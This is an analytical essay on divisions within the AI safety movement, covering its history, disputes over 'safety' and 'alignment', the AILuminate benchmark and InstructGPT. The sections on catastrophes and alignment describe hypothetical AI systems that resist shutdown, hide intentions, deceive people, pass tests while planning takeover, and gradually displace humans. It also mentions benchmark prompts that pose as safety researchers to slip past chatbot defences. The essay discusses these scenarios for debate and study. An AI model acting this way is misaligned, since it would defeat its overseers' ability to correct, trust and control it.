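# Divisions within the AI safety movement: present harms, catastrophic risk and the meaning of "safety"

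## Who is in the AI safety movement, and what they fear

AI safety is work to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. People do it in universities, AI companies, government institutes and campaign groups, and they disagree about which harms the term covers. Some mean catastrophe: mass death, a seizure of power by whoever controls the most advanced systems, or loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Others mean any harm from AI, including present-day discrimination, surveillance and unlicensed copying. The disagreement matters in practice because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?*, the boundaries of a research field affect who works with whom, which projects are taken seriously, and whom officials treat as an expert.

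Most people in the AI safety movement come from one of two traditions. The catastrophic-risk camp worries most about mass death, loss of control over AI or a seizure of power. It grew out of internet forums of the 1990s and 2000s. The present-harms camp worries most about damage that AI already does. It draws mainly on AI ethics, an academic tradition that studies fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of systems in use.

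### From the Extropians to Coefficient Giving

The catastrophic-risk tradition began among technology enthusiasts. Around 1995 a teenager named Eliezer Yudkowsky joined the Extropians, a mailing list for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome the biological limits of human life. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* describes the list's influence as outsized. Its members popularised the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. They included Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who later wrote *Superintelligence*, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. In 1998 Yudkowsky wanted to reach the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence, "as fast as possible". By 2001 he was trying to work out how to design a benevolent AI. He never found an answer that satisfied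 him, and he now wants AI development to stop.

These people had ties to the AI companies despite their worries. At a party after a 2010 conference on the singularity, Yudkowsky introduced Legg and Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, to the investor Peter Thiel, who gave them their first major investment within weeks. Yudkowsky's blog grew into LessWrong, a web forum about clear reasoning and one of the few places in the 2010s where people took the prospect of AGI seriously. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, reportedly organised a LessWrong reading group. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the technique of training models on human judgements of the models' answers, often posted on the forum.

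Much of the movement's money and staff came from effective altruism, a philosophy and social network devoted to doing the most good. It started in Oxford with evidence-based giving to people in extreme poverty, which remains a core part of its work. Some of its leading thinkers later began giving more moral weight to people not yet born, a view called longtermism. Longtermists consider extinction far worse than the deaths it involves, because it also prevents everyone who would have lived afterwards from existing. So the network turned to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's prospects. By 2019 its leading thinkers ranked rogue AI as the most pressing existential risk of the coming century.

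The network's main funder, Open Philanthropy, took some persuading to support AI safety. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, sharply criticised Yudkowsky's institute in 2012. Open Philanthropy nonetheless began making AI safety grants in 2015 and made risks from advanced AI a formal focus in 2016. By Justen's count, the grants have since passed $530 million. In November 2025 the organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and in its announcement it takes credit for having "jumpstarted the field" of AI safety and security (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

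That is a funder's description of its own grants, and Justen discloses that the same funder supports the journalism centre where he works. But critics with no such tie draw a similar picture. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, also emphasise large infusions of capital, including money that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed in 2022, before his exchange went bankrupt. They call the result an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. In their account, four activities sustain it: web forums and careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. In the typical path they sketch, a computer science student joins a campus group that reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job building language models, and reads the forums'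 safety papers in the evenings.

Little of this depended on universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who built their own intellectual community and so avoided academia's problems, but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. This separation made it harder for Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) to collect safety papers for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to AI safety alone, and had to gather much of the work from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers.

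### From biased algorithms to DAIR

AI ethics took a more conventional academic route. In February 2018, researchers held a full conference at New York University's law school, building on more than four years of workshops on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. The organisers expected more than 450 people. The conference has been called ACM FAccT since 2020 and remains one of the field's two main venues.

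The early papers illustrate the field's concerns. One prizewinning paper examined an algorithm that helps staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child maltreatment to pursue. Another paper in the proceedings, PMLR's *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (2018), dealt with discrimination through targeted online advertising. These systems were already in use, and the people they affected had seldom chosen them. Justen credits much of the field's early energy to research from 2016 that revealed racial bias in facial recognition and in tools for prison sentencing.

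Two institutes brought the tradition's concerns into politics. Meredith Whittaker and Kate Crawford co-founded the AI Now Institute in 2017. Its stated targets are unbridled commercial surveillance, the consolidation of power in very few companies, and a lack of public accountability. Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in December 2021, a year after Google ousted her as co-lead of its Ethical AI team. She wanted researchers to set their own agenda, rooted in their own communities and free of technology companies' influence. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) names as funders the Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center, all established philanthropies with no roots in effective altruism.

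AI ethics, like the catastrophic-risk camp, grew up partly inside the industry it now wants to restrain. Facebook's research arm and Google helped to pay for the 2018 conference. According to AI Now Institute's *Silicon Valley is stumped*, when AI Now started, Crawford was a principal researcher at Microsoft and Whittaker had founded a research group at Google. AI Now's refusal of corporate money and DAIR's insistence on independence came later.

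### People who fit neither tradition

Safety teams at AI companies recruit from both traditions but are not accountable to either. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-known example. Seven senior OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leadership to take safety seriously enough. The daily work of such teams covers the concerns of both traditions. A safety evaluation may test whether a model will write hate speech and also whether it will explain how to make a dangerous chemical. Some of Anthropic's safety staff have written openly about whether people who fear advanced AI should help to build it.

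Creators' rights campaigners object that companies train models on books, pictures and music without the consent of the people who made them. They are concerned as much with property and livelihood as with the technology. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list this complaint among AI's harms as data theft. Justen associates it with "Bluesky AI", a loose left-leaning coalition, nicknamed after the social network, that has absorbed much of the older ethics camp.

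Child-safety groups, which want to protect minors from AI products, are harder to place politically. Justen counts child safety among the newer concerns of AI safety advocates and also among the concerns of the American populist right. Populists such as Steve Bannon and Marjorie Taylor Greene distrust large technology companies in general. They fear for jobs, children, and traditional family and religious values. In 2025 they took the same side on an AI bill as the left-wing senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren.

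### A narrow movement and a wide one

"The AI safety movement" can mean the network that includes LessWrong, effective altruism and the organisations that Coefficient Giving supports, or, more broadly, everyone who seeks restraint on AI, for whatever reason. Only accelerationists, who want faster progress and little or no regulation, are clearly outside the broader movement.

Neither sense has a clear boundary. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, spent their careers in mainstream research and backed warnings of extinction in 2023, so they share the narrow movement's fear but not its history. As people like them joined, Justen writes, the camp also came to worry about job losses and concentrated power, and its common complaint became that companies gather enormous power without taking responsibility for the harm they do to society. AI Now could make the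 same complaint. Yet Justen still treats the ethics camp as separate, and he describes "open wounds" within the narrow network over whether to trust Anthropic. The wide sense groups together people who probably don't see themselves as part of the same movement, such as Bannon and Gebru.

Philosophers also disagree about what the research field covers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend what they call the Safety Conception, on which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They contrast it with a Catastrophic Conception, which limits the field wholly or mainly to disasters from future systems. They think researchers often profess the broad definition but act on the narrow one. They favor the broad one because it would lead people to judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits.

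Even this broad definition leaves out part of AI ethics, as they acknowledge. Some questions in the field are not naturally about reducing harm, such as whether a company's power over people is legitimate, or what justice requires for someone an algorithm has already wronged. This may be one reason many people in AI ethics do not want the label "safety", though the more obvious reason is that they do not want to be associated with others who use it. In a July 2023 post that OODA Loop republished, the linguist Emily Bender objected to journalists' talk of a "schism" between safety and ethics, calling it ahistorical. She contrasted people who work on actual harms with people whose fears come from "fantasies" of all-powerful machines. She has a good case on the history, since the Extropian list and the fairness workshops were never part of a single movement.

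In 2023, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further, arguing that a bundle of ideologies they named TESCREAL drives the pursuit of AGI itself. DAIR's *TESCREAL* lists these as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. For anyone who accepts the argument, the people who warn about AGI and the people who build it belong to one ideological family, so a truce with those who warn about it would not address the problem. *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, an essay by a researcher in the field, says that ethicists mistake safety people for accelerationists, accelerationists mistake them for ethicists, and the safety people would like to be friends with both. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) documents that safety and ethics researchers seldom write papers together, which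 reinforces the distance between them.

### The catastrophes

An AI takeover is the fear most closely tied to the narrow movement. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024), a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, argues that people could build a machine vastly better than any human at the thinking needed to take over the world, and could do so in the not-too-distant future. Unless they make sure that its goals match human values, it may develop very different goals and put those first. The effort to prevent this is called alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what people intend or value.

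A further argument is supposed to explain why a mismatch would be dangerous and not merely annoying. An agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, gathers resources and hides its intentions until nobody can stop it. The stock example is an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. It has nothing against people, but it resists being switched off because that would mean fewer paperclips, and it takes resources that people need to live and uses them in its factories. Häggström adds that it would not need robots at first if it could persuade or deceive humans into acting for it.

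He concedes that nobody has proved the claim about alien goals, and he calls the early examples of deception by GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, isolated and relatively harmless. Specialists also disagree about whether takeover is the main threat. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports interviews with 17 safety experts. Many held the traditional view that a takeover by misaligned AI is the main threat, but the interviewers found more opposition to such standard views than they had expected.

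People with bad goals could use AI to make weapons even if the AI has no strange goals of its own. A terrorist group, for example, might use a model to help make and release a dangerous pathogen. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite work that lists bioterrorism among the catastrophic risks of advanced AI, along with cyberterrorism and autonomous warfare.

Some people in the movement fear that even AI that works as intended could concentrate power in the hands of whoever controls it. According to Justen, this fear helped to create OpenAI, which Sam Altman and Elon Musk founded so that Hassabis could not set up an "AGI dictatorship" through DeepMind. AI Now has a related complaint about the power that very few companies already hold.

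People could also lose their influence gradually, without a coup or an attack. Häggström recommends the "production web", a scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, to readers who cannot take the paperclip scenario seriously. In it, companies increasingly hand their management to AI because those that do outcompete the rest. The automated firms eventually trade mostly with one another, nobody can stop them, and their growth slowly uses up what humans need to survive.

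### The present harms

The list on the other side is longer and the items are more familiar. Most of them have already happened to somebody.

- Discrimination: hiring algorithms disadvantage women and racial minorities, an example that Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, takes from the political scientist Virginia Eubanks.
- Surveillance: authorities use facial recognition that is less accurate for some racial groups than for others.
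- Abuse: a man threatens his partner with faked explicit photographs. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, raised this case at a 2023 summit on AI safety and asked, "is that not existential for her?"
- Labour exploitation: companies rely on poorly treated workers to sort and label the material that models learn from.
- Unlicensed use of creative work: an illustrator's pictures end up in a model's training data without the illustrator's consent.
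- Loss of privacy: a user coaxes a chatbot into repeating somebody's personal details from its training data.
- Environmental damage: training and running large models consumes a great deal of electricity.

The catastrophic-risk camp uses "existential" for risks to humanity as a whole, but Harris's question applied the word to one woman. Wang reads the remark as the question "safety for whom?"

### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

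People often divide the movement into one camp that works on near-term problems and another that works on long-term ones. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that people used this distinction to mean several different things, sometimes within a single definition. One widely read guide to AI policy, for example, defined near-term issues by date, as those society faces today, but long-term issues by technology, as those that will mainly arise once AI is much more advanced.

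The confusion muddled real debates. Bostrom had warned about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. But Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence being close. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that the two really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem already.

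They replace the single line with four dimensions, each of which is a spectrum. Capabilities and impacts concern time. The first is how advanced the AI is, and the second is how far in the future its effects on society lie. Certainty and extremity have more to do with researchers' motives, since some prefer problems they understand well and others prefer those with the highest stakes. Surveillance is an example of why four dimensions are more useful than one.

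| Dimension | The question | Where surveillance falls |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Does the problem come from current AI or from much more advanced AI? | Mostly from current AI, such as facial recognition and commercial tracking. More advanced systems could read and interpret everything a population writes. |
| Impacts | Do the effects come at once or much later? | Both. A false match can put the wrong person in a cell tonight; people who grow up under constant observation may cease to expect privacy. |
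| Certainty | How well do researchers understand the effects? | Well for biased error rates in facial recognition, poorly for slow changes in what people regard as private. |
| Extremity | How large is the harm? | Anything from one wrongful arrest to a government that can find and crush all opposition. |

Whether surveillance is a "near-term" issue depends on the row, and researchers from both traditions have claimed it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count surveillance among the social harms, while the work they cite on catastrophic risks includes surveillance by states. The two-way split also makes it easy to overlook the long-lasting effects of fairly ordinary AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone, who place most of their own research in this area, ask whether injustices from current algorithms could lead to irreversible inequalities.

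The scheme has limits, and its inventors admit some of them. The dimensions are not independent, because work on the most extreme harms usually relies on speculation. The old division also has some basis. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mapped 3,550 papers, they found that ethics researchers had long focused on injustice and tangible harm, while safety researchers mainly tried to anticipate what more capable systems might do. But that difference has more to do with certainty and capabilities than with timing.

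Häggström notes that in 2020 the most respected forecast put transformative AI about three decades away, and that by 2024 many estimates had fallen below ten years. He proposes dropping "long-term" altogether for an event that many experts expect so soon. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas object to both "near-term" and "long-term" in *Views on AI aren't binary* (2024, first circulated in 2023). They argue that "near-term" is inaccurate because bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, and that it can make the people who work on them sound short-sighted. "Long-term", they say, makes its users sound far-sighted about dangers that may arrive within a decade. They also object to "ethics", since longtermism is itself an ethical theory, and to using "safety" for extinction alone, which implies that a biased police tool is not a safety matter for the people it harms.

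Clearer terminology would not make the camps agree. Bristow and colleagues think they disagree partly about probability. The catastrophic-risk camp expects continued progress to eventually produce autonomous systems that nobody can control, while the ethics camp thinks there is almost no chance of this in the foreseeable future. They also differ in their values. Some people may want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations. Others may put those who are worst off now first, which gives them reason to work on social justice however likely uncontrollable AI is. People combine these beliefs in different ways, and Bristow and colleagues find that the political left and right each include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who dismiss it.

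## How "safety" and "alignment" came to cover both copyright and extinction

People in the movement argue even more about the words "safety" and "alignment" than about "near-term" and "long-term". Engineers run safety tests to see whether a chatbot will infringe copyright, and campaigners use the same word when they warn that AI could kill everyone. "Alignment" first referred to a problem about superintelligence and later came to mean a step in making commercial chatbots.

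### Twelve hazards, one grade

Anyone who builds a safety test has to decide what safety includes. MLCommons, a non-profit industry body that makes benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems), had to do this for a test suite called AILuminate. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe version 1.0, which sends a chatbot thousands of prompts designed to draw out dangerous, illegal or otherwise unwanted answers. The prompts fall into twelve hazard categories, which MLCommons sorts into three groups:

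- Physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive).
- Non-physical hazards: intellectual property, defamation, non-violent crimes, hate, and privacy.
- Contextual hazards, which matter in some products but not in others: sexual content, and specialised advice on elections, money, health or law.

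A chatbot fails a weapons prompt if its answer enables, encourages or endorses making weapons such as nerve gas. It fails an intellectual property prompt if its answer infringes somebody's rights, and a health prompt if it gives advice without a disclaimer, even if the advice is correct. Each failure counts the same towards the overall grade.

The official test has 12,000 secret prompts, 1,000 for each category. Some imitate naive users who ask outright for something harmful. Others imitate users who know a little about chatbots' defences and pretend, for instance, to be safety researchers. A panel of language models marks whether each answer violates the rules, and human raters check a small sample. The chatbot's score is the percentage of its answers marked as violations.

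MLCommons turns the score into a grade by dividing it by a reference system's score. For the reference, it takes the two best-scoring small, openly available models and uses the worse of their scores. A chatbot with at most half the reference's rate of violations gets "Very Good". Up to one and a half times the rate is "Good", up to three times is "Fair", and anything higher is "Poor". Only "Excellent" has an absolute threshold, which is violations in 0.1% of answers. None of the fifteen systems in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, all from 2024, earned that grade. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got "Very Good" and OpenAI's GPT-4o got "Good".

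Much depends on the equal weights. Suppose, for example, that two models perform equally well in ten of the categories and differ only on weapons and intellectual property.

| Invented results | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Violating answers on weapons, out of 1,000 | 5 | 40 |
| Violating answers on intellectual property, out of 1,000 | 135 | 40 |
| Violating answers in the other ten categories, out of 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
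| Score with equal weights | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Score if each weapons prompt counts ten times | 1.4% | 2.6% |

With equal weights, Model B ranks as safer. If the reference system scores 1.2%, B gets "Good" and A gets only "Fair", although B helped with weapons eight times as often. Counting each weapons prompt three times is enough to reverse the order. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard, so a careful buyer could notice the problem, but it designed the overall grade for people without technical knowledge who are deciding whether to buy or release a system.

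Ghosh and colleagues don't claim that the grade measures risk. They define risk as a combination of an event's likelihood and the severity of its consequences, and they say that they did not develop their categories to assess actual harm. The working group made its design decisions by consensus, so its members had to agree on a list of categories. That is probably much easier than agreeing on how severe copyright infringement is compared with providing a recipe for nerve gas.

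Most other safety tests have the same limitation. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 166 relied mainly or entirely on pass-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels they chose.

Yu and colleagues suggest weighting failures by how often real users make each kind of request. They try this on Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, which refused about 98% of test requests about self-harm and 85% of those for sexual content. In a large collection of real conversations, however, requests for sexual content were more than a hundred times as common. Multiplying the share of requests that the model did not refuse by how common they are gives about nine unrefused requests for sexual content per 1,000 queries, against about one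 per 100,000 for self-harm. (The results they print for sexual content and for violence do not follow from their own inputs, and may be in each other's rows.)

Weighting hazards by how often users ask about them would make AILuminate's grade more informative about ordinary use, but the weapons category would then count for almost nothing, since very few people ask a chatbot for help with anthrax. Weighting by severity would make that category count for much more, but the grade would be less informative about ordinary use. I expect the present-harms camp to prefer weighting by frequency and the catastrophic-risk camp to prefer weighting by severity, so test designers would face this disagreement even with a better formula.

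AILuminate covers many hazards but leaves out the main concern of each camp. It has no category for loss of control, which a test of single questions and answers could hardly detect. It also omits bias, which MLCommons says requires a longer context or repeated interactions to assess, though a pilot project is comparing answers to pairs of prompts that differ only in gender. The intellectual property category doesn't address creators' main objection, that companies trained their models on unlicensed work, so a chatbot trained on pirated novels could still pass every copyright prompt.

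### Gemini's founding fathers

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini posted pictures it had made of America's founding fathers as Black men. Google soon suspended the tool's ability to generate pictures of people. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield*, from June 2024, explains that image generators learn from the internet and so may portray professionals only as white. Retraining a model would take months and a great deal of money, so companies instead added guardrails, which are patchy corrections to the finished model. A guardrail against all-white pictures can produce absurd results like Gemini's if it is too strong.

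Many conservatives took the pictures as proof that the big AI companies were "woke". The dispute became one about safety because companies and officials had begun to use that word for fairness and content moderation too. Albergotti (2024) reported in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that Google had recently moved most of an AI ethics group into its Trust and Safety team. The new US AI Safety Institute's mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills.

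Yudkowsky told Albergotti that broadening definitions is usually foolish, because "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks" and people do better to think about different problems differently. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group long concerned with existential risk, wanted people to be more precise and to say "deepfakes" if they were worried about deepfakes. Mike Solana, a venture capitalist and critic of content moderation, thought the confusion was deliberate and benefited people "obsessed with the DEI stuff", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion.

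Albergotti agreed with the critics and compared AI to workplace safety. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration protects workers from physical harm, and nobody asks it to also prevent discrimination, retrain people who have lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions. He also feared that work against bioweapons would suffer politically if it shared a name with decisions about the ethnicity of people in pictures. Someone who attended a White House AI advisory committee meeting that week had the same worry.

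The comparison is a good argument for separate agencies but a weaker one for separate work on the models themselves. A factory's guard rails have little to do with its hiring policy, but a chatbot's refusals to write a racist joke and to explain how to culture anthrax both come from how its developers trained and filtered it. The same people may well have worked on both.

Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, argued that "safety" should cover a broad range of harms. She said that technologies without proper checks serve power and profit at the expense of human rights and democracy, so making advanced AI safe includes protecting those values. She also said that academics and companies' trust and safety teams had always used "safety" broadly, and that the British government had tried to narrow it in 2023 when it announced an institute for technical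 problems of future systems. Politically, she added, voters in both parties worry about teenagers' mental health, fraud against elderly people and the surveillance of workers.

*"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, an insider's recollection, gives the catastrophic-risk camp's rival history. In this account, people who feared extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 and deliberately made it broad enough to include problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing, hoping this would make their own concern respectable. That only partly helps Yudkowsky, who suspected that researchers on bias were broadening the word "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts". If the recollection is right, his own side had started the broadening about a decade earlier, to attract recruits.

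Albergotti's political fear proved justified. Axios reported in June 2024 that Elon Musk was leading an effort to redefine AI safety as the removal of guardrails, arguing that training an AI to be politically correct amounts to training it to lie. The Trump administration and parts of the technology industry later used safety's association with "wokeness" to dismiss worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction alike, as *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* recounts, and some people in the field began to say "AI security" instead. I doubt that a narrower word would have prevented this. Conservatives would have objected to the pictures whatever Google called the team responsible, and companies that wanted fewer rules already had a reason to belittle warnings of extinction.

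### Three meanings of "alignment"

"Alignment" was supposed to be more precise. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, the sequel to the essay on "safety", says the word was originally meant to name the technical problem of building an AI that people could put in charge of things and trust not to turn against them. It says people soon used the word more loosely, for the whole effort to keep AI from destroying humanity and for the community engaged in it.

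Paul Christiano, whose training technique the previous section mentioned, defined alignment more narrowly. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018), he calls an AI aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Suppose an assistant buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned, because it was trying to do what the operator wanted. Better knowledge of the operator's preferences would make it more useful but not more aligned.

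The definition deliberately excludes mistakes, even moral ones, and the problem of working out what is right. Christiano considered those problems less urgent and thought they would need very different techniques. He also admitted that his definition was imprecise. What an AI's training rewarded does not necessarily show what the AI is trying to do. Evolution "rewarded" humans for having many descendants, but few people organise their lives around that.

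Such a narrow definition changes which risks an estimate covers. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano explains that a 10% risk estimate covers only cases in which people try to build an AI that does what they want and end up with one that isn't even trying to. Anyone who took the 10% as his estimate for all AI risk would think him more optimistic than he was.

The third meaning came from a practical problem. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had learned only to predict the next word of text from the internet, so it did not reliably follow instructions. To get the French for "apple", a user might type a list of fruits with their French names, end it with "apple" and an arrow, and let the model continue the pattern. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) call this mismatch between predicting text and following instructions "misalignment" in *Training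 language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Christiano, who had left OpenAI by then, is a co-author.

Their remedy, which produced a set of models called InstructGPT, had three steps:

1. Forty contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt. From rankings on 33,000 prompts the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers the contractors would prefer.
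3. The language model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to earn higher scores.

About 85% of the time, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was the same size. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Not everyone accepted that this was alignment. The LessWrong post *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone* classes getting GPT to follow instructions as work on capability, or what an AI is able to do. The result for the small model counts against that view, because the training mostly got it to use abilities it already had rather than making it larger or more knowledgeable.

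The objection is stronger if it is about motives. Ouyang and colleagues measured whether people liked the answers, but Christiano's definition concerns what the system is trying to do, and a good answer is only indirect evidence of that. Three cases illustrate the difference, the first from Christiano and the other two invented.

| Case | Keeping AI from destroying humanity | Christiano's definition | The InstructGPT approach |
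|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant buys apples for an operator who prefers oranges | Irrelevant | Aligned: it was trying to do what the operator wanted | Failure: a rater would prefer oranges |
| A chatbot gives a terrorist a working recipe for a pathogen | Failure, if the pathogen could end humanity | Aligned with the terrorist | Failure: the aims include avoiding harm |
| A powerful system gives good answers in every test while it plans to seize control | Failure | Not aligned | Pass: raters see only the answers |

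The last case worries the catastrophic-risk camp most. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* uses the term "assurance problem" for the difficulty of telling whether an AI is trustworthy, and suggests that this problem may be harder than alignment itself. The essay argues that when a company describes its model as aligned, it can only mean that the model seems aligned to the company's own staff. A reader who has the first or second meaning in mind will hear a much stronger claim.

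### Whose values?

All three meanings leave open whose wishes an AI should follow, which is the question AI ethics would ask first. Christiano's definition doesn't specify the operator, who could be anyone. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had to choose real people, and they acknowledge that they aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not with any broader notion of "human values". The contractors had passed a screening test. Most of the prompts were in English and came from people trying out OpenAI's models.

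The results also give AI ethics researchers a reason to be wary of the word "alignment", because a model could become much better aligned, in its makers' sense, without becoming any less biased. When asked for respectful answers, InstructGPT gave about 25% fewer toxic responses than GPT-3, but it did not significantly improve on two standard tests of bias.

The procedure has no place for people who are neither operators nor raters. For example, a customer might ask a model for a book cover in the style of an illustrator whose pictures were in its training data. A model that does its best to comply is aligned with the customer, but the illustrator loses a commission, so better alignment of this kind leaves the illustrator worse off.

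Some people in the catastrophic-risk camp have the same concern on a larger scale. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* points out that developers could align AI with companies that care about profit and not fundamentally about people, or with a small group that stages a coup. It therefore distinguishes intent alignment, where an AI does what someone meant it to do, from value alignment, where it acts on someone's values without waiting for instructions. Intent alignment is enough for a translation app, but an AI that runs a company would need value alignment, and even small differences in values could matter if people could not take its power back.

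*"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* proposes new words for a similar distinction, using "aimability" for the ability to point an AI at a goal and "goalcraft" for choosing the goal. In informal Twitter polls by its author, respondents split about evenly over which of the two "alignment" meant. Polls of one person's followers are weak evidence about the field, but they suggest that the confusion was not limited to outsiders.

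### "Notkilleveryoneism"

The people most afraid of extinction saw both of the words they used, "safety" and "alignment", change meaning. *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* cites its author's 2021 doctoral thesis, which said that "alignment" was becoming more popular than "safety" and was more specific to existential risk. About five years later the two words had changed places, and a researcher told the same author, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff".

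Years before that conversation, Yudkowsky and others had already begun to use the joking term "AI notkilleveryoneism". *What are the differences between AI safety, AI alignment, AI control*, an explanatory page, traces it to a sense that the other terms drift to include smaller risks. A word that means "not killing everyone" should be hard to stretch to self-driving cars or polite chatbots. In March 2023, a post on the website of Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment)", with the older word in brackets to explain the new one.

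They also had a complaint about "safety" that was unrelated to bias or copyright. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that people can already build AI that won't destroy the world, since any weak enough system is safe in this sense. The hard part is building AI that is both safe and powerful enough to matter, and the word "safety" doesn't convey the need for power.

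"Notkilleveryoneism" did not replace "safety" or "alignment". It is hard to imagine a government department using the word, and it is too narrow, since it leaves out disasters such as an AI taking permanent control and leaving only a few million people alive. More sober writers say "AI existential safety", which covers that case, but they have to explain the term every time.

### Should "safety" cover all harm?

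Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the catastrophic-risk camp should stop trying to keep the term "AI safety" for itself. They count a project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They are asking which definition would be best to have, not how people use the term. In their view, a good definition should explain why the field's central projects belong together, and it should help to reduce harm.

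On the first standard, they argue that a definition in terms of future catastrophe excludes too much of what safety researchers do. Most technical work consists of experiments on existing models, such as trying to make them resist manipulation or to find out how they work inside. The results apply to small harms as well as large ones. A language model writes hate speech and bomb instructions because its training text contained both. They also reject a third definition, on which AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that looks for hazards in things like aircraft and power stations. That definition would exclude the philosophical arguments about whether an AI would seek power, because nobody settles those with engineering methods.

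For the second standard, they imagine three research communities. One ranks projects by how much harm they are expected to prevent, another considers only future catastrophes, and the third accepts only engineering methods. They argue that the first should prevent the most harm, because the other two rule out useful projects and knowledgeable people in advance. They add that a narrow definition encourages gatekeeping. For example, if two papers reported the same experiments on the same model, only the one with a paragraph about superintelligence would count as safety research. A narrow definition would also let companies express concern about the distant future while resisting rules that would work today.

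One objection to defining "safety" so broadly is that the term no longer helps set priorities. If copyright infringement and extinction are both safety problems, someone still has to decide which gets funded. Harding and Kirk-Giannini discuss a version of this worry, that work on catastrophe would lose its priority. They reply that it would lose only its automatic priority. A community that ranks projects by merit would still put this work first if it prevented more harm than other work, though Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that it doesn't.

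I think this answers the objection insofar as it is about the word "safety". Medicine covers both acne and cancer, and doctors still know which to treat first. A narrow definition of safety doesn't rank harms either. It excludes present harms without comparing them with future ones, and it leaves open how to choose between, for example, work on bioweapons and work on rogue AI.

But doctors can set priorities because they broadly agree about how bad cancer is and how likely it is to kill. The two camps have no such agreement about extinction. Suppose two people both want to prevent as many deaths as possible, but one puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 10% and the other at one in a million. In a world of eight billion people, the first expects 800 million deaths and the second expects 8,000. They could accept the same definition of safety and the same rule for ranking projects, and still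 produce opposite rankings. Copyright is even harder to rank because its harm isn't measured in deaths.

This also weakens the argument from the three imagined communities. The first community does best, unsurprisingly, because it ranks every project by the harm it can be expected to prevent. A real community would not learn how to make that ranking just by adopting the broad definition. AILuminate's designers, for example, accepted a broad list of hazards but had no common scale for them, and gave every prompt the same weight.

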